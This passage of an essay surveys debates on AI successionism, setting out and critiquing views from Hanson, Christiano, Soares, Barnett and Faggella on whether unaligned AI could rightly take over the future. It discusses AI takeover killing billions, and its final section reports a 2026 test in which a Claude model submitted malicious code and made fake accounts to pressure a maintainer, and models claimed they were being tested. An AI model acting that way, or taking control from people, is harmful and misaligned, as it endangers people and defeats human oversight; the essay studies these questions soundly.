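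Hanson (2025) used the same idea in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that knowing how a mind was trained does little to help its makers predict what it will want once it is powerful. Their example is that evolution produced humans who like ice cream and use contraception, which would have been very hard to predict. Hanson objected that this reasoning would condemn any descendants who differ from us, because selection and culture also shape future people in unpredictable ways. He also doubted that joy is rare among possible minds, and that people can influence AIs only at the start, since there might be a long period in which people reward good behaviour and react to bad.

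This shows that unpredictability alone cannot justify treating AIs differently. But human descendants will probably keep much of our biology. People in almost any culture feel pain and usually care about family and friends. An AI may have neither trait unless its developers build it in or the AI picks it up in training. Hanson thinks culture makes humans nearly as pliable as AIs, but the range of past human cultures is weak evidence about minds that do not share our bodies or brains.

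In his main reply, Carlsmith grants Hanson's prediction for the sake of argument. If the values of future humans would drift until the world they made was worthless to us, even after we had understood it fully, then anyone who wants the future to have value should try harder to steer it. Human drift would be a second danger, and it would not reduce the danger from AI.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to impose their values on us. Carlsmith answers that this is a poor test, because almost any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that nobody replaced it with one whose values were different. A better test would be whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they failed. Perhaps Aristotle, after a long enough argument, would have seen that slavery was wrong. But Hanson cannot easily rely on that answer, because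 he denies that reason was the main cause of changes in values.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations, and thinks alignment researchers should too. He says influencing which people will exist is different from brainwashing someone who already exists, but admits that AI training looks more like brainwashing than creating a mind from scratch does. This discomfort is a reason to leave AIs room for moral growth, but their starting values still matter.

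Hanson's recent writing has moved some way towards steering. In a 2024 talk outlined in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he said cultural drift scares him because there are now far fewer separate cultures, and less war and famine to weed out the ones that work badly, so harmful changes can accumulate. Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* reports his warning that the present world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive one. Hanson's *The End of Culture* (2026) proposes to replace accidental cultural change with "deliberate steering". People would have to learn to manage cultures, build more competent governments and change common values so that they favour adaptation.

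Hanson now agrees that cultural drift is a reason to steer, but he wants to steer towards whatever survives and spreads. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes capitalism will shape the cultures of AIs, because people seem more willing to let markets run the AI world than their own. He opposes laws that would align AIs by "slaving AI to human culture", since they would prevent this. One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. Hanson hopes for something close to what Critch fears, an economy of competing machines that no longer needs people. They disagree more about whether to welcome that result than about what competition will do.

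### Space and thermodynamics

Schmidhuber expects the most capable AIs to leave Earth for space, which is hostile to humans but suits robots. Space also offers far more energy, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. He thinks AIs will mostly be interested in one another, though some will stay curious about life, at least until they fully understand it. In his view, they would have little reason to harm us. He has also argued that no international halt to AI could hold, because countries have different goals.

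Even if he is right about where AIs will end up, they will start here, and the nearest materials for building spacecraft and power stations are on Earth. AIs could also do harm without being hostile. Humans have wiped out many species, often just by hunting them for food or clearing the land they lived on. This counts against the claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, at the Toronto conference that Rifat describes, that there are virtually no historical instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. AIs might give up very little by sparing the Earth, but they would still need a reason to do so, and giving them one is alignment work.

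Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders draw on a hypothesis from another physicist, Jeremy England, that matter supplied with energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. They see life, intelligence and markets as products of this tendency, expect ever larger and smarter civilisations to use ever more energy, and think people should help the process along. Since the process does not favour biology, they claim no special loyalty to biological humans. Many supporters, however, are simply optimists about technology who expect people to flourish.

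England's hypothesis describes how matter behaves and does not imply that using more energy is good. As David Hume argued, a claim about what is the case does not by itself establish what ought to be. A forest fire dissipates energy very quickly, but that does not make it good. An AI that turned the planet into paperclips might use more energy than a civilisation of happy people, which would make it the better successor by this measure. If physics guaranteed the outcome, there would also be no need for a movement to promote it. Sutton makes the same move from "is" to "ought" when he calls AI inevitable and then says people should embrace it, as does Hanson when he appeals to what natural selection favours.

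Accelerationists have a better argument that doesn't depend on physics. They think competition among many developers will produce good AI more reliably than any regulator could, because customers will abandon systems that don't serve them. They also think strict safety rules would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Competition does discourage some failures of alignment, since few people will pay for an assistant that ignores their instructions. But customers can respond only to the faults they notice, and they may be happy with an AI that harms someone else.

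## The view that a good successor must be made good

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, thinks that some unaligned AIs would make good successors but that nobody should count on getting one. In his essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he asks whether we would be glad of what an AI did with the rest of the universe, mostly leaving aside what happens to people on Earth. He disagrees both with people who would be happy with whatever their AI descendants chose to do and with alignment researchers who think no unaligned AI could be a good successor.

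### Christiano's search for a good successor

In Christiano's usage, an aligned AI tries to do what its operators want, whereas a good successor may want something else. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI.

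He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for about 25 per cent of what we lose by failing to align it, but said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. In the small model, if an unaligned outcome is worth 25 per cent of the good one, the motive for alignment work falls by only a quarter.

Christiano distrusts easy sympathy for AIs because people who feel it tend to confuse whether an AI's welfare matters with whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted. A cruel person can suffer and deserve help without being fit to run a country. He also thinks comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate as the usual comparison to children. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space in pursuit of some distorted version of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. Developers will be able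 to make AIs that are extremely good at winning sympathy. People might then hand the future to an automated PepsiCo that seemed more human than they did, and anyone who objected would look like a moral monster.

An unaligned future could also be worse than an empty one. A commenter on the essay, who gives priority to reducing suffering, pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behaviour. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of worker minds that feel pain, if that were the most efficient way to get work done. If an unaligned outcome were worth −100 in the small model, the motive for alignment would double.

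Christiano argues from the golden rule that some unaligned AIs would be good enough. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth harming those of another planet, much as he would be about one country harming another. If an AI were as likely to turn out well as any civilisation that evolved as ours did, he thinks a "good cosmic citizen" might hand it control rather than risk extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same phrase in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He suggests that we may have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that fits into a wider community of minds, and that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be arrogant.

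To explore how people might identify such an AI, Christiano describes a procedure that he admits is "completely insane". Humanity simulates evolution until a civilisation slightly less mature than ours appears, then shows it the real world and lets it take over. If every civilisation did this, each would give up one world, gain another and avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction. But a selfish civilisation would take the new world and keep the old one. The simulators would therefore release a civilisation only if tests showed that it would make the same sacrifice. Even a selfish civilisation has some reason to cooperate, because it can't be sure it isn't inside someone else's test.

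A commenter objected that predicting what aliens would do might be about as hard as alignment, because the simulators could not run the aliens' whole future, which would soon include AIs the aliens had built. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could watch the aliens under many different conditions and ask them to explain their decisions. Nobody can do anything like this now, but even in the thought experiment, people trust an unaligned mind only after extensive testing.

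Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that was probably good. People with an aligned AI can think for longer and hand over the future later if they decide to, but they could not undo a bad handover. He therefore treats a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard. He called the question of which AIs would be good successors "both neglected and time-sensitive", and his best guess was that it is the most important question in moral philosophy. People must answer it before they hand over control, whereas most moral questions can wait until an aligned AI can help people think.

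### Whether good values come free

People who favour succession often suspect alignment researchers of prejudice against machines. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, rejects the charge in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). If the future were full of strange artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand, he would count that as a win. But he expects AI on its present course to produce a desolate universe with no fun or wonder of any sort.

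Soares distinguishes personal tastes, such as liking vanilla ice cream, from the wish that everyone, including aliens, should get what they enjoy. He fears that AIs will lack this wider wish, though his critics think he wants AIs to share his tastes. The wish covers all kinds of minds, but it is still a human value, and a mind it covers, such as an ant queen's, need not share it.

This shows that an intelligent being could lack concern for others, but not that AIs probably will. Soares admits that he is stating his position more than arguing for it. One commenter suggested that humans became generous because they evolved in groups where helping others benefited the helper, and that training AIs together in similar conditions might have the same effect. If so, good values might be fairly easy to instill, though developers would still have to choose that kind of training.

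Christiano disputed a different claim, that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. Humans, the only intelligent species we know of, spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, he argued, and an AI that spent even a billionth on us could probably let us live. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

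Soares replied that an AI could care about our preferences in many ways, most of which would go badly for us. It might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Christiano thought this made kindness sound much harder than it is, since most people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask what it wanted, learn that it did not want to be murdered, and not murder it.

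Both made concessions. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but warp them to suit itself. Christiano granted that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it were trained long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap. Another commenter worried that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty, in which case survival could be worse than death. The opening post of a later forum thread, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, still described the dispute as "unresolved".

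The dispute matters enormously to people alive now, but much less to the value of the whole future. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on humans would spend the rest on something else, and Soares's essay is about whether that something else would be any good. Christiano largely agreed with Soares on this point but thought he had misunderstood Sutton. Christiano said he had asked Sutton, who agreed that, other things being equal, it would be better to hand over to digital copies of human minds than to powerful AI. Sutton objected to alignment because he thought that in practice it meant trying to create a slave society.

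Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay is more specific about what a successor might lack. Even an AI that wants only paperclips will study physics, because physics helps it make them. But art may depend on social drives that AIs don't share, and music on accidents of how human brains work. Consciousness may come with only a few kinds of information processing. Alexander would also like the successor to be many distinct individuals instead of one hive mind.

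A successor with all these qualities could still wrong us. Alexander's alien fleet may well have them all, but he would still resist it because it is coming to kill people who have a right to live. He asks whether anyone would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. A successor must therefore also respect other beings' rights, and he thinks an AI he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default". In his view, making a successor we can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we can trust with humanity's fate.

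Some people would refuse even a good and peaceful successor. In *Why I am not a successionist*, the writer imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and kind, painlessly sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The writer would rather our actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total value. Making the successor better cannot meet this objection, because it rests on loyalty to one's own line. Even so, the writer thinks it would be worth trying to create a good AI successor if human extinction were almost inevitable.

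### Barnett's case that little would be lost

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, challenges the assumption that an unaligned AI would probably make a poor future. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future contains the most welfare or satisfied preferences, no matter whose. Alignment changes what AIs want, but unaligned AIs would also satisfy their own preferences, and on this view satisfying an AI's preferences counts as much as satisfying a person's. Alignment therefore makes the future better only if it leads to more minds with good lives, or to better lives for them, and Barnett sees no clear reason to expect either.

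Barnett argues that unaligned AIs may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it is probably not a rare accident. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information that way too. An AI with an odd goal could still enjoy reaching it. Barnett finds a person's desire for a luxury watch no nobler than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, and thinks satisfying either desire could be good for whoever has it.

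He also doubts that people would use aligned AI to create as much welfare as possible. Few people are total utilitarians. They mostly want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and when they breed conscious creatures in large numbers, they usually do it for food. Many would protect wild land that could otherwise hold data centres full of happy digital minds. Unaligned AIs would learn from human writing and pick up human ideas about what is valuable, and some might care more about welfare in general than people do.

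If Barnett is right, a total utilitarian would value the good and unaligned outcomes in the small model about equally, and would have almost no motive for alignment. They could even have a motive against it, since Barnett thinks unaligned AIs might do better than we would. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would give unaligned AIs legal standing and some control of the future, as we do with children who don't share all our values.

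Barnett nevertheless supports useful alignment work because people alive today matter, and aligned AIs would protect them and make them richer. His view weakens the case for delaying AI much more than the case for aligning it. AI might cure diseases and greatly extend lives, and some people would die waiting for it. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which, on one common assumption about how much people value extra wealth, the gains could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra wealth falls off faster than that, the gains would justify much less risk, unless AI also makes people live much longer.

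Two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah, replied under the post. Greenblatt argued that most of the future's value will come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, since a computer running the best possible lives could produce far more value than one that made goods and happened to be conscious. Even a small minority of altruists would therefore matter. If most people spent their wealth on status symbols such as land on Earth, the 10 per cent who wanted to do good on a vast scale might buy most of the computing power cheaply. Greenblatt also expects that, after long reflection, thoughtful humans would agree more with one another than with AIs.

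Shah used a toy model to show why a random change of values is bad from the perspective of anyone who already has values. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives yours a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI with *S* sets of values drawn at random has an *S*-in-a-million chance of including yours, and gives yours a weight of 1/*S* if it does. The expected weight of your values is then one in a million, a thousandth of what the aligned AI gives them.

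Barnett answered that human generations change their values too, and that many kinds of mind might independently come to care about good experiences because the idea is simple, just as many civilisations might build pyramids. Shah expects to share much more with future humans than with AIs. Shah's model draws values completely at random, so much depends on how far training on human data gives an AI human values. If an unaligned AI had an even chance of adopting humanity's whole mixture of values, your values would keep about half their weight instead of a thousandth. Alignment would then be worth much less than Shah's figures suggest, but still a great deal.

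Greenblatt also pointed out that Barnett's premises support a different plan. If humans and unaligned AIs would both waste most of the future, we could do much better by building a successor with good values and willingly handing over to it. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a similar argument that a decision-making system should be judged by the quality of its decisions, and that a handover to AIs that pursue the good need only be better than the alternative. Someone who accepts Barnett's low opinion of what humans would do with the future could therefore have a stronger motive to shape AI's values and less reason to make it obey.

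### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who organises events about succession, wants an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. According to WIRED's report on his San Francisco gathering, he requires it to have consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and generating new kinds of experience. He thinks most of what is valuable in the universe remains undiscovered, and that humans are unlikely to find it by themselves. He expressed this view in a tweet quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*: "if it’s dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life".

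Faggella knows his view sounds unusual. When Brad Carson said at Faggella's New York symposium that AI could be just a tool, Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed, according to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

Samuel's description of successionists as opponents of alignment only partly fits Faggella. Faggella objects to AI that serves humans forever, but he told WIRED that his group, if anything, favours slowing AI progress to make sure it goes in the right direction, and he has called for international governance of advanced AI. His podcast, The Trajectory, covers how people should "define and create a worthy successor", according to the page for its episode with Joe Carlsmith, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. Robert Wright interviewed him in January 2026, and their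 topics included "succession scenarios to avoid" (NonZero Newsletter, 2026). Someone who wants to avoid some successors and create others has a reason to influence what AIs value.

However, Faggella's two traits would not be enough to make a successor safe. A conscious AI could keep discovering new experiences forever and still kill everyone on Earth, and Alexander's alien fleet might well have both traits. To rule that out, Faggella would have to add something like respect for the lives of weaker beings. Also, nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, so a developer could easily declare a successor worthy without knowing whether it was.

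### What recent models do

Barnett's hope rests partly on AIs absorbing human moral ideas in training. Today's models clearly learn these ideas, but that does not ensure they act on them. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When researchers asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, yet telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate.

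Researchers had turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks for the July test, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what ordinary users would see. But Anthropic had trained the model to behave well, as it does all its models, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who expects good conduct to arise without effort. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also more often included the claim that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

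Directed work can help make an AI good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. But those failures were already well understood and easy to score, and the methods might not work as well on a much larger model that had learned to recognise when it was being tested.

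Neither study measures moral worth. A model that passes every test for deception could still feel nothing, or it could feel a great deal and want a future that nobody else would value.
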